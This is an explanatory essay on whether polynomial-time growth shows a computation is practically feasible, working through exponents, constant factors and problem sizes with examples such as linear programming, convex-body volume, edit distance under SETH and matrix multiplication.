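# Does polynomial growth in search effort show that a task is feasible? Exponents, constants and the choice of problem size

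## What it means to call polynomial growth feasible

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows as the problems get larger. Its best-known distinction is between polynomial and exponential growth. Textbooks call a problem feasible, or tractable, if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and infeasible if the work multiplies by a fixed factor every time the size goes up by one. The field has used this distinction for sixty years, and people outside it now argue that a search is practical because it takes polynomial time or hopeless because it takes exponential time. Such arguments appear in debates about whether anyone can build human-like AI, how hard it was for evolution to produce minds, and the resources needed to improve a language model. Whether they work depends on what "feasible" means in the premise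 and what it means in the conclusion, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

### A search with numbers in it

A courier has n parcels and wants to know whether two of them together weigh exactly 100 kilograms. A simple way is to try every pair. Ten parcels make 45 pairs, and n parcels make n(n−1)/2. If the courier needs three parcels that together weigh 100 kilograms, there are n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triples to try. If any number of parcels will do, there are 2^n subsets to try, because each parcel is either in or out.

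| Parcels (n) | Pairs | Triples | Subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 | about 10^9 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 34,220 | about 10^18 |
| 90 | 4,005 | 117,480 | about 10^27 |

Here n is the problem size, the number chosen to measure how large an instance is, and the effort is the number of trials. The effort for pairs and triples grows polynomially, meaning that it stays below c times n^k for some fixed constant factor c and exponent k. For pairs, c is 1/2 and k is 2; for triples, c is 1/6 and k is 3. The effort for subsets grows exponentially. Going from 30 parcels to 31 adds 30 pairs and more than a billion subsets.

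These counts are for particular methods, and faster ones exist. Sorting the parcels by weight speeds up the search for a pair, and the search for a subset can be done faster than by trying every one. Complexity theorists therefore classify a problem by how the running time of the best possible method grows, measured on the hardest instance of each size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.

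Computer scientists write claims about growth in big-O notation. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026), a philosophical study of P, gives the standard definition, under which f(n) is O(g(n)) if there are constants c and n₀ such that f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for every n ≥ n₀. The number of pairs is O(n²), and so is 7n² + 5,000n. So is a function that takes arbitrary values up to n = 10^30 and equals n² after that. The constants c and n₀ must exist, but nobody has to state them. Such a claim is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as n increases without limit.

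### The budget test

Someone with an actual instance to solve needs a different kind of statement. They have a budget B, the largest effort they can pay for, and the instance is feasible for them if

c · n^k ≤ B.

If c · n^k is only an upper bound on the effort, a value within B shows that the task is feasible, but a value above B does not show that it is infeasible. Calling the effort polynomial means only that some c and k exist. To apply the test, we must find their values, the problem size n and the size of B separately.

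We take 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations as a large budget. This is fifty times the threshold that Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much computation goes into training AI models, used when it searched for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Estimates at this scale are rough. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch infers a language model's training computation from its benchmark scores.

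With that budget and one operation per trial, the courier could test every pair among about 30 trillion parcels, or every subset of 88 parcels. With a budget a hundred times larger, the courier could test every subset of 95. This helps explain why people came to treat polynomial growth as the boundary between what can and can't be done.

### What Edmonds and Cobham wrote

The proposal goes back to two papers of the mid-1960s. In *Paths, Trees, and Flowers* (1965), Jack Edmonds gave an algorithm for maximum matching. The problem starts with a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some pairs of them, and asks for as many lines as possible such that no two share a point. Pairing off compatible roommates is a problem of this type. In a section headed "Digression", Edmonds explained what he meant by an efficient algorithm. The difficulty of the obvious method grew exponentially with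 the size of the graph, while that of his own grew "only algebraically", with an upper bound of order n^4 for n points.

Trying every set of lines exceeds the yardstick budget once there are 14 points all joined to one another, because their 91 lines form 2^91, or about 2.5 × 10^27, sets. A method that takes n^4 steps, with a constant factor of one, stays within the budget up to about 4.7 million points. Edmonds thought that for practical purposes the difference between algebraic and exponential order was often more important than the difference between finite and infinite.

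He also wrote that growth rate was one criterion among others that were "equally valuable", and that it was rough in practice, partly because nobody will ever consider problems beyond a certain size. He warned that a "rigid criterion" could hold back good algorithms that did not meet it, and mentioned the simplex method for linear programming, whose order of difficulty was then unknown.

Alan Cobham gave the other paper as a talk in 1964 and published it the following year. He wanted to know whether multiplying is intrinsically harder than adding. Cook (1983) explained in a Turing Award lecture that "intrinsically" meant the answer should not depend on the machine. *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, quotes Cobham's case for P. He wrote that the class "seems a natural one to consider" because different general kinds of computing machine all seem to lead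 to it, and because combining functions from the class produces more functions from the class. His reservation was that the physical side of computing is the main concern in this subject, unlike in the older theory of what is computable at all. Later writers called the claim that the feasible problems are exactly those in P the Cobham-Edmonds thesis. Ladha and colleagues point out that neither man said P had to be the right account of feasibility.

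Cobham's two reasons are still the main ones, and both deserve a closer look, because each comes at a price.

Whether a task belongs to P does not depend on which reasonable machine performs it, but the exponent does. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works by moving a head along a tape. It can recognise a palindrome of n letters in a number of steps proportional to n if it has several tapes, but needs a number proportional to n² if it has only one. A random-access machine, which resembles a real computer, can fetch any memory cell directly, and a multi-tape Turing machine can imitate T of its steps in O(T³) steps. This independence from the machine makes P a stable object to prove theorems about, but membership in P is too coarse to show how many steps a computation will take. A calculation of 10^9 steps is trivial for a laptop, while the cubic bound for the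 Turing machine is of order 10^27, twice the yardstick. The phrase "reasonable machine" is also loose. Theorists exclude models that add arbitrarily large numbers in a single step, but they have yet to agree on how to treat quantum computers, which have a polynomial-time method of factoring whole numbers with no known counterpart on ordinary machines.

The other reason is that combining polynomial-time procedures gives another polynomial-time procedure. Running one after another takes polynomial time because the sum of two polynomials is a polynomial, and running one inside every step of another does too because the product is also a polynomial. Narrower classes such as "at most quadratic time" lack this property, called closure. Ladha and colleagues mention that the polynomial-time functions are the smallest class that contains everything computable in quadratic time and is closed under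 such combinations. So anyone who accepts that quadratic procedures are feasible, and that feasible procedures stay feasible when combined, must also accept that everything in P is feasible, including procedures that take n^200 steps.

But the second premise is false for a fixed budget. At n = 1,000, a quadratic procedure takes a million steps. Running a quadratic procedure inside each step of another takes 10^12 steps, and five nested levels take 10^30, about two thousand times the yardstick, even though each level looks harmless when someone adds it.

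### One size at a time

An asymptotic statement implies nothing about any single size, because big-O constrains f(n) only from some n₀ onwards and leaves both n₀ and the constant factor c unspecified. A proof that a problem takes O(n²) steps is therefore compatible with any number of steps at n = 50, or at n = 10^12. Likewise, an exponential lower bound is compatible with very few steps at either size.

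If a problem has finitely many instances, someone could in principle write all the answers into a table, and a program that looks them up would never need more than some fixed number of steps. Its effort would be O(1), the lowest growth rate in big-O terms. Every such problem is therefore in P, however hard its instances are to solve.

Chess is the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* considers chess generalised to an n × n board, and gives deciding whether White can force a win from a given position as an example of a problem for which all known methods search a number of cases that grows at least exponentially. Ordinary chess, where n is 8, is in P because it has finitely many positions, so a finite table could list the answer for each one. But that table is too large for anyone to write out. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds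 one of twelve kinds of piece, which allows about 10^71 arrangements. Most of these are illegal, but the legal ones still far outnumber the operations in the yardstick budget.

In *On Feasible Numbers* (1995), the logician Vladimir Sazonov made the same point. He allowed that theories of polynomial-time construction might be informative about n × n boards for large n, but asked, "what about 8 x 8?" He also described a variant of chess in which knowing that a strategy exists is little help in playing. Each side makes two moves at a turn, and the game has a fixed maximum length, such as 100 moves. White can always avoid losing, because if Black had a winning strategy, White could open by moving a knight out and back, leaving Black to move first from the starting position, and then use that strategy. The argument is sound, but White can't learn from it which moves to play.

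The textbook illustration of the gap uses two invented running times: n^200, which is polynomial and so counts as feasible under the thesis, and 2^(0.00001n), which is exponential and so counts as infeasible. At n = 2, the polynomial algorithm already needs 2^200 steps, about 1.6 × 10^60, which exceeds the yardstick by a factor of more than 10^33. Only instances of size one are within reach. The exponential algorithm needs just 2^10, or 1,024, steps at n = 1,000,000, and it stays within the yardstick until n is nearly nine million. The polynomial algorithm does eventually become the faster of the two, but only from around n = 580 million, where each needs roughly 10^1750 steps.

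### A definition or a rule of thumb

Some people respond to the example of n^200 by saying that problems people care about seldom have exponents that large. They are defending a rule of thumb that polynomial growth means a problem is feasible. Others say that n^200 is feasible because they define "feasible" as polynomial. Supporting the rule of thumb takes different evidence from supporting the definition.

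Ladha and colleagues mostly examine the thesis as a kind of definition that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept with an exact, theoretically useful one. An explication need not fit ordinary usage at every point, so classing n^200 as feasible is a drawback of this one but doesn't refute it. Machine independence and closure count in its favour. Ladha and colleagues acknowledge that these considerations make P a plausible and stable choice but don't show that it is the only one. Usage of "feasible" varies too much to single out one definition. For example, specialists in property testing, which studies how much one can learn from a small sample of the input, regard even reading the whole input as infeasible.

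As a rule of thumb, the thesis is an empirical generalisation. When people can solve a problem for all the instances they meet in practice, it is typically because someone has found a polynomial algorithm, and when they can't, typically nobody has found one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers this pattern as a roughly inductive case for the thesis. The pattern is decent evidence, but it comes from problems that computer scientists chose to work on, and whose algorithms they then spent decades improving. It transfers poorly to a process that nobody designed, or to a problem for which nobody has yet established an exponent. Machine independence and closure don't support the thesis as a rule of thumb, since they hold just as well for n^200 as for n².

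If people want to know whether the effort a task takes is practical, feasibility could be defined by a fixed limit. Strict finitists in the philosophy of mathematics tried something close to this. They held that arithmetic should deal only with numbers we could reach in practice, for instance by counting. Alexander Yessenin-Volpin, the best known of them, questioned whether an expression like 10^12 denotes a number at all. The difficulty is deciding where the reachable numbers stop. Zero is small enough to reach, and if n is small enough, so is n + 1, so every number is small enough, including the ones the finitist wanted to exclude. Michael Dummett, who made this objection famous in 1975 under the name of Wang's paradox, concluded that the position was incoherent. One reply, due in essence to Rohit Parikh, is that the contradiction takes one step of reasoning for each number on the way up,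 so a derivation that reaches an enormous number is too long for anyone to carry out. This reply has persuaded few philosophers to become strict finitists.

Gorbow and Linnebo (2026), in *Feasible constructivism*, propose a way around the paradox. They start from Dummett's view that we grasp an arithmetical statement by knowing which constructions "we are capable of effecting" would prove it. If that phrase means what we can do in practice, it seems to lead to strict finitism. Gorbow and Linnebo instead take it to mean what a procedure can do in time polynomial in the length of its input. The limit then rises with the task, every number has a successor, and nobody has to draw a line between small numbers and large ones. They object that a fixed limit would only reflect the contingent capacities of one finite system, while scientists look for principles with general explanatory power.

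That may well be a fair objection to a theory of what arithmetical statements mean, but it doesn't apply to someone with a task and a budget, who is asking what a particular finite system can do.

The polynomial definition avoids the paradox because it applies to growth rates, not numbers. If n^k is a feasible rate, then so is n^(k+1), but no series of such steps reaches 2^n, which grows faster than all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the reason the definition is stable. The paradox returns when the problem size is fixed. At n = 1,000, each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the effort by a thousand, so n^8 is 10^24 steps, which is within the yardstick, while n^9 is 10^27 steps, which exceeds it.

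Somebody therefore has to draw the line, and its exact position is bound to be a little arbitrary. This matters less in practice than the philosophical debate might suggest. Sazonov could imagine no "universally accepted border point" between feasible and non-feasible numbers, but he was still sure that 2^10 is feasible and 2^1000 is not. People can disagree about whether the largest feasible computation today is 5 × 10^26 operations or ten times that, but at n = 1,000 the difference only determines whether the largest feasible exponent is eight or nine.

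## The exponent: how the degree of a polynomial limits what can be solved

Rearranging the budget test, c · n^k ≤ B, gives the largest instance that someone can solve:

n_max = (B/c)^(1/k).

The largest solvable problem size therefore grows only as the kth root of the budget. The table assumes a constant factor of one and a round budget of 10^26 steps, a fifth of the figure used earlier.

| Exponent (k) | Largest n for 10^26 steps | Largest n for 10^29 steps | Gain from a thousandfold budget |
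|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^13 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 32 times |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^8 | 4.6 × 10^9 | 10 times |
| 7 | about 5,200 | about 13,900 | 2.7 times |
| 20 | about 20 | about 28 | 1.4 times |

With a thousand times the budget, a search of degree 20 can handle eight more items. At these budgets it does worse than trying every subset, and it takes fewer steps only above about 143 items. Degree 20 is less artificial than the textbooks' n^200, because the computation needed to lower a language model's error rises as about the 20th power of the factor by which the error is reduced.

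The constant factor also changes the largest solvable n by only its kth root. If every step takes a million times as long, the largest n falls by a factor of 1,000 when k is 2, but by a factor of only about 2 when k is 20. Faster hardware and more efficient code therefore do little to raise the largest n when the degree is high.

Solving for k instead gives the largest exponent that a given size allows, log(B/c)/log n. With 10^26 steps, the exponent can be at most 4.3 for a search over a million items and 2.9 for a search over a billion.

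### Problems that need any exponent one names

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first version of the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. The theorem implies that for any exponent k, P (the class of problems solvable in polynomial time) contains a problem that no algorithm solves in n^k steps.

The proof builds such a problem. A program is a string of symbols, so one program can take another as its input. Let D be a program that takes the text of a program M, of length n, and runs M on that text for about n^20 steps. If M finishes, D gives the opposite of M's answer. Otherwise, D answers no. Suppose some program Q gave the same answers as D on every input and always finished in comfortably fewer than n^20 steps. Given the text of Q, D would run Q to the end and give the opposite answer. This contradicts the assumption that Q and D always agree, so no such Q exists.

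A large constant factor might make Q too slow on its own text, but the text can be lengthened with meaningless padding until n^20 is large enough. D needs somewhat more than n^20 steps, because running another program step by step adds overhead, but D still finishes in polynomial time. The problem D solves is therefore in P, and the same construction works for any exponent in place of 20.

Ladha and colleagues accept the theorem but think its examples don't matter, since theorists construct them only to be hard. That is mostly fair, but the examples resemble a fairly ordinary question, whether an arbitrary program will answer yes within n^20 steps. No general method can answer that much faster than running the program. Still, the theorem doesn't show whether problems that arise for other reasons are also this hard.

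### The record of falling exponents

Defenders of the rule of thumb say that large exponents are rare in practice. According to Aaronson's survey *P ?= NP* (2017), most of the problems in P that computer scientists care about take linear, quadratic or cubic time. When the first polynomial algorithm for a problem takes n^6 or n^10 steps, later work often lowers the exponent, or the algorithm runs much faster in practice than anyone can guarantee. Avi Wigderson went further in *Mathematics and Computation* (2019), quoted on John D. Cook's blog, writing that very few polynomial algorithms for natural problems have exponents above 3 or 4, although at discovery the exponent "may have been 30 or 40". With 10^26 steps, an n^30 algorithm could handle only seven items, so his remark implies that problems regularly go from hopeless to easy.

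Linear programming is the standard example. The goal is to find values of n variables that make a weighted sum as large as possible while satisfying a list of linear inequalities, as when a refinery decides how much of each fuel to make from a limited supply of crude oil. The inequalities enclose a region with flat sides, and if there is a best value, it occurs at some corner of the region. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, starts at one corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring one. It visits about 2^n corners on regions that mathematicians designed to make it slow, but usually far fewer on the programs that businesses solve. It was in wide use decades before anyone had a polynomial algorithm for linear programming.

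Around 1980, Leonid Khachiyan showed that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time. The method encloses the solution in a high-dimensional ellipsoid and shrinks the ellipsoid step by step. Ladha and colleagues give its complexity as O(n^4 L), where L is the number of bits needed to write the program down, and they judge the degree too high for practical use. The degree in n is higher than 4 because L also grows with n. A program with as many inequalities as variables has n² coefficients, so L is at least n² and the bound is at least of order n^6.

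Narendra Karmarkar's interior-point method of 1984, which moves through the inside of the region, reduced the n^4 to n^3.5. Pravin Vaidya later lowered this to n^3 and then n^2.5, each still multiplied by L. The best bound is now about n^2.38, close to the time needed to multiply two n × n matrices. But simplex, an exponential-time method, was what first made linear programming feasible. People relied on it for more than thirty years, and the first polynomial-time alternative was no use to them.

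Factoring polynomials followed the expected course more closely. Factoring splits a polynomial with integer coefficients into simpler ones, as x² − 1 splits into (x − 1)(x + 1). Older methods took roughly 2^m steps to find a factor of degree up to m. In 1982 Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász found a polynomial algorithm, and Ladha and colleagues put its worst case at about n^8 steps for a polynomial of degree n. Within two years the bound had fallen to n^6, and it now appears to be about n^3. A supercomputer of the early 1980s could run 10^12 steps in a couple of hours, enough to factor a polynomial of degree about 30 at n^8 steps, or 10,000 at n^3.

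Primality testing was Cobham's example of a problem that might be infeasible. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena proved that it is in P. Their first bound on the number of steps was about n^12, where n is the number of bits, and Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance later found a variant with a bound of about n^6. For a 1,024-bit number, n^12 is about 10^36 and n^6 is about 10^18. People who need large primes for cryptography mostly use a randomised test from the 1970s instead. It takes about n^3 steps per round, roughly a billion at this size, and each round has at most a one in four chance of passing a composite number.

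### Volume, from the twenty-third power down

Exponents fell furthest for the volume of a convex body, a solid that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The algorithm can ask whether a given point lies inside the body. Any deterministic algorithm needs exponentially many such questions, even for a very rough approximation. In 1989 Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan showed that an algorithm that makes random choices needs only about n^23 questions, where n is the number of dimensions. Jia, Laddha and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Isotropy and Volume to KLS*, list the improvements since then and add their own. Each question requires about n² arithmetic operations, so the exponent for the total number of operations is higher by two.

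| Year | Questions | Operations in total | Largest n for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | n^23 | n^25 | about 11 |
| 1990 | n^16 | n^18 | about 28 |
| 1990 | n^10 | n^12 | about 150 |
| 1990 | n^8 | n^10 | about 400 |
| 1993 | n^7 | n^9 | about 770 |
| 1997 | n^5 | n^7 | about 5,200 |
| 2003 | n^4 | n^6 | about 22,000 |
| 2020 | n^3.5 | n^5.5 | about 53,000 |

These sizes leave out logarithmic factors and the extra effort needed for accuracy. Every algorithm in the list also takes effort proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the relative error. An error of 1% multiplies the effort by 10,000, which reduces the last entry to 10,000 dimensions and the first to about 8.

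The total number of steps is a product of several factors, and researchers lowered them separately. The algorithms take a random walk inside a body until the walker's position is close to uniformly random. They repeat this for a series of bodies that grow from a ball to the full shape, and estimate how much the volume increases from one body to the next. In the 1997 version, the series had about n bodies, each body needed about n random points, and each point took about n^3 steps, for a total of about n^5 steps. The 2003 version replaced the bodies with about √n probability distributions that needed about √n points each. Each point still took about n^3 steps, so the total fell to about n^4.

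Some of the early reductions came from better proofs about the walk. A sharper geometric inequality lowered the exponent from 23 to 16, and a better analysis of errors lowered it from 10 to 8. Someone who wants a guaranteed answer has to run the walk for as many steps as the proof requires, even if far fewer would have been enough. Much of the original exponent therefore came from loose proofs that mathematicians could tighten, which helps explain why first exponents can be so high and fall so fast.

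The number of questions fell from n^23 to n^5 in eight years, but took another twenty-three years to fall to n^3.5. The algorithms first have to transform a long, thin body into a rounder one, and *Zeroth-order Logconcave Sampling* (2025) still gives n^3.5 as the best bound for that step. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) gives the same exponent for drawing the first random point from a general body. Finding the volume of a well-rounded body takes only about n^3 questions.

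### Exponents that stay

Some exponents stop falling because they can't go much lower. Finding the point of a convex body that lies furthest in a given direction, using the same kind of question, once had a polynomial bound of higher degree and now takes about n² questions. *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* (2026) proves that this number can't fall much further. The exponent for Edmonds's matching problem has stopped falling without any such proof. His n^4 became n^3 and then n^2.5 for graphs in which most points are joined, and Ladha and colleagues report no further improvement in four decades.

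Low exponents like these seldom cause difficulty, but an exponent of seven does. Chemists who want an accurate energy for a molecule often use a coupled-cluster method called CCSD(T). It first assumes that electrons fill the lowest available orbitals, then corrects for the ways in which electrons avoid one another. The correction that takes the most computation considers three electrons moving together from three occupied orbitals to three empty ones. Each term is labelled by these six orbitals and requires a sum over a seventh, so the effort grows as n^7, where n is the size of the molecule, when the numbers of occupied and empty orbitals both grow in proportion to n. Doubling the size of the molecule multiplies the effort by 128, and increasing it tenfold multiplies the effort by ten million.

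Chemists have used the method since 1989, and programs that carry it out as defined still take on the order of n^7 steps. Local versions of the method neglect most of the interaction between distant electrons. Their running time grows almost linearly for large molecules, but they introduce a small error in the energy. Nobody has proved that computing an accurate energy requires n^7 steps, but so far chemists have had to choose between a high exponent and an approximation.

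Even a quadratic-time algorithm can be too slow if n is large. The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. The usual algorithm fills in a table with a row for each letter of one string and a column for each letter of the other. Each entry is the edit distance between the parts of the two strings up to that row and column, and the algorithm computes it from three neighbouring entries. Two strings of n letters need n² entries.

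A human genome has about 3 billion letters, so comparing two sequences of that length takes about 9 × 10^18 steps. Backurs and Indyk (2014), in *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time*, cite an estimate that aligning the human and mouse genomes this way would take about 95 years, or around three billion steps a second. The same comparison would use less than a ten-millionth of a budget of 10^26 steps. Comparing every pair among a million genomes would exceed that budget, since it takes about 4.5 × 10^30 steps.

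Researchers have been trying to improve on quadratic time since the early 1970s. The best exact method takes O(n²/log² n) steps, so the exponent is still two. At 3 billion letters, log² n is about 1,000, and the saving could be worthwhile if the hidden constant were small.

### Why the quadratic probably stays

Fine-grained complexity is the study of exact exponents within P. Researchers can seldom prove that a problem needs n² steps, so they show that a faster algorithm would refute a hypothesis about some other problem. For edit distance, the other problem is satisfiability. An instance is a formula with N variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause gives values for some of the variables, and at least one of those variables must have the value given. The task is to decide whether any assignment satisfies every clause, and the obvious method tries all 2^N assignments.

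The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) holds that no algorithm for satisfiability is much faster than trying every assignment of the variables. *Quadratic Conditional Lower Bounds for String Problems and Dynamic Time Warping* (2015) states it as the claim that there is no fixed ε > 0 such that, for every limit on clause length, an algorithm can solve the problem with N variables in O(2^((1−ε)N)) steps.

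Satisfiability can be linked to a quadratic by splitting the N variables into two halves, each with m = 2^(N/2) possible assignments. Each half-assignment becomes a row of zeros and ones with one entry per clause, where 0 means that the half-assignment satisfies the clause and 1 means that it does not. Two half-assignments, one from each side, together satisfy the formula exactly when their rows never both have a 1 in the same place. Such rows are called orthogonal. Checking every pair takes about m², or 2^N, comparisons. If an algorithm could find an orthogonal pair in m^(2−δ) steps for some fixed δ > 0, satisfiability would take about 2^((1−δ/2)N) steps, and SETH would be false.

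Backurs and Indyk supplied the second stage, which turns each row into a string. Two strings from opposite sides have one fixed edit distance if their rows are orthogonal and a slightly larger fixed distance if they are not. Both distances have to be fixed because edit distance adds up local differences, and a few pairs with very large distances could otherwise hide an orthogonal pair. Backurs and Indyk then joined the strings on each side into one long string. The edit distance between these two long strings is below a threshold exactly when an orthogonal pair exists. An algorithm that computed edit distance in n^(2−δ) steps, for any fixed δ > 0, would therefore refute SETH. *Quadratic Conditional Lower Bounds* extends the result to strings of zeros and ones, so the difficulty doesn't depend on a large alphabet.

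SETH is unproved, and it would imply that satisfiability is not in P, which is also unproved. Backurs and Indyk believe it because decades of work on satisfiability have produced no faster algorithm. The long failure to find a faster algorithm for edit distance is the same kind of evidence. The reduction strengthens the case that edit distance is hard, because a fast enough algorithm for it would also speed up satisfiability, so the failures on satisfiability count as evidence too. *Simulating Branching Programs with Edit Distance and Friends* (2015) explains that disproving SETH would also establish a new limit on what certain small circuits can compute, a major result of a type that theorists have found very hard to obtain.

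The result still leaves open the possibility of large savings for someone comparing two genomes. It rules out a running time of n^1.99, which at 3 billion letters would save only about a fifth of the work, but it doesn't rule out dividing n² by a higher power of log n, which could save far more at that size. Later work narrowed this gap. Mao and Rubinstein (2026), in *Approximation Schemes for Edit Distance and LCS in Quasi-Strongly Subquadratic Time*, report that removing even a few more logarithmic factors would refute other assumptions and imply new circuit limits.

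As in chemistry, people can reduce the effort if they accept a different task. Mao and Rubinstein list a method that takes about n^1.6 steps, or 1.5 × 10^15 for two genomes, but its answer may be about three times the true distance. Their own method comes as close to the true distance as the user likes, but improves on n² by less than any fixed power of n. Exact methods also take fewer steps when the strings are nearly alike. If they differ in one letter in a thousand, the effort falls by a factor of about a thousand.

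SETH also implies that some natural problems in P have high exponents. Suppose a town wants to choose k of n sites for fire stations so that every other site is next to one of them. Mihai Pătraşcu and Ryan Williams showed in 2010 that, for any fixed k of at least 3, solving this in n^(k−ε) steps would refute SETH. If SETH is true, the exponent therefore grows with the number of stations. For 20 stations it is about 20, and no algorithm can lower it. Even if checking a choice took only one step, 10^26 steps would be enough to try every choice of 20 sites from only about 175.

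### Whether the record supports a forecast

The selection objection to the rule of thumb also applies to falling exponents, since people chose these problems and made progress on them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, provides a small example. Somebody selected the physics simulations in its summary of progress in algorithms afterwards, because better software had sped them up. Aaronson makes a broader point about experience with hard problems when he says that people don't even try searches they believe to be hopeless.

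Sherry and Thompson looked for a fairer sample in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They took 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and traced how the worst-case growth rate of each had changed, counting all the exact algorithms for one problem as a family. About half the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved enormously, typically by going from exponential to polynomial time. Between 1940 and 2019, a cubic family had a 1.55% chance each year of becoming quadratic, and a quadratic family had a 0.5% chance of becoming linear. If those rates held for fifty years, a cubic family would have a 54% chance of becoming quadratic in that time, and a quadratic family a 22% chance of becoming linear.

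This shows that improvement is far from automatic, even for problems that textbook authors thought important. But it isn't quite a test of Wigderson's remark. Many of the families that didn't improve had little room to do so, since 19% started at n log n or better. The classification also groups everything between n^3 and exponential together, so it doesn't show how often an exponent of 10 or 20 falls to 3. Some selection remains, because Sherry and Thompson kept only problems that at least one research paper had addressed.

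A good reply to the selection objection is that theorists do publish polynomial algorithms with very high exponents, such as the n^23 algorithm for volume. If many natural problems outside families like the fire stations really needed n^15 steps, we would expect to find a fair number of published algorithms stuck near that exponent. Ladha and colleagues say there are almost none. This is evidence about problems that have a precise statement and a polynomial algorithm. When a new problem of that kind has a high first exponent, it's reasonable to bet that the exponent will fall.

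This pattern may not hold for an unstudied search. Ladha and colleagues describe it as a social phenomenon, in which people refine a method once someone has found the idea that brings the problem into P. Nobody has found that idea for an unstudied search, and it may not exist. The exponent may also belong to a process that can't change its method, so a better algorithm elsewhere wouldn't help. And if the exponent comes from measurements of the process's effort, a tighter proof won't lower it.

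At n = 1,000, as before, n^8 steps are feasible and n^9 are not. The total exponent for volume was 25 in 1989 and is 5.5 now, so a prediction in 1989 that computing volumes in 1,000 dimensions would become feasible would have been right. There was already a proof of polynomial growth, a bound that was clearly loose, and a group of mathematicians eager to improve it. Without any of these, a forecast that the exponent will drop far enough is little more than a guess.

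## The constant factor: when the better growth rate is the slower method

Suppose two methods solve the same problem, one in a · n^p steps and the other in b · n^q. The first has the lower exponent (p < q) but the larger constant factor (a > b). Setting the two efforts equal gives n^(q−p) = a/b, so the methods cost the same at the crossover size

n* = (a/b)^(1/(q−p)).

Below n*, the method with the worse growth rate is faster. If one method takes 10^6 · n² steps and the other takes n³, the constants differ by a factor of a million and the exponents by one, so the crossover is at n = 10^6. At n = 1,000, the quadratic method takes 10^12 steps and the cubic method 10^9, so anyone who chose by growth rate would wait a thousand times longer. Both methods take 10^18 steps at the crossover, so someone who can run fewer steps than that will never solve an instance large enough for the quadratic method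 to be faster.

When the exponents are close, even a modest difference in the constants can put the crossover out of reach.

| Difference between exponents | Crossover if the constant is 10 times larger | 1,000 times larger | A million times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10^6 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10^6 | 10^12 |
| 0.1 | 10^10 | 10^30 | 10^60 |
| 0.01 | 10^100 | 10^300 | 10^600 |

Suppose one method's step count grows as n^2.9 and another's as n^3, and the first has a constant only ten times larger. The first method takes fewer steps only when n exceeds 10^10. If the cubic method has a constant of one, both methods take 10^30 steps at n = 10^10, which is ten thousand times a budget of 10^26.

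### Matrix multiplication

The schoolbook way to multiply two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the answer is a sum of n products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so a program can repeatedly cut large matrices into quarters and save one product in eight at every level. This reduces the number of multiplications to about n^2.807. For n = 1,024, Strassen's method takes 7^10, or 282,475,249, multiplications, while the schoolbook method takes 1,073,741,824.

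The saving is smaller than it looks, because Strassen's method adds blocks together 18 times at each level, while the schoolbook method adds them four times. If we count additions too, the schoolbook method takes about 2n³ operations and Strassen's about 7n^2.807, so the two are equal near n = 670. By an exact count, Strassen's method takes 5% more operations at n = 512 and 8% fewer at n = 1,024. Programmers can do better by switching to the schoolbook method once the blocks are small, and some software libraries use Strassen's method this way for large matrices.

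Methods with lower exponents have been far less useful. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists the records since 1969. The exponent fell below 2.3755 in 1990 and has hardly fallen since. Work that first appeared in 2024 lowered it to 2.371339. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered it to 2.371177, using machine learning to search for better constructions. If the constants were equal, these 36 years of improvements would save about 6% of the work for a matrix with a million rows.

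Zadeh's method lowers the exponent by a further 0.00001776. If its constant were 1% larger than that of Dupont and colleagues' method, it would be faster only above about 10^243 rows. Zadeh says that the exponent alone doesn't determine a practical crossover size.

In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Most earlier records came from Strassen's laser method, which starts from a small algebraic identity that computes several overlapping matrix products with few multiplications. The method combines many copies of that identity and discards terms until the remaining products no longer overlap. According to *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2024), this approach cannot get below 2.3078 with its usual starting identity. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) traces the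 improvement to a way of merging overlapping products into one larger product. This step alone lowers Strassen's bound from 2.479 to 2.322 when applied to the identity he used in the 1980s.

Outside researchers soon confirmed the bound with their own proofs. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) extended it to every number system in which division works and showed that its ingredients can't give a lower exponent.

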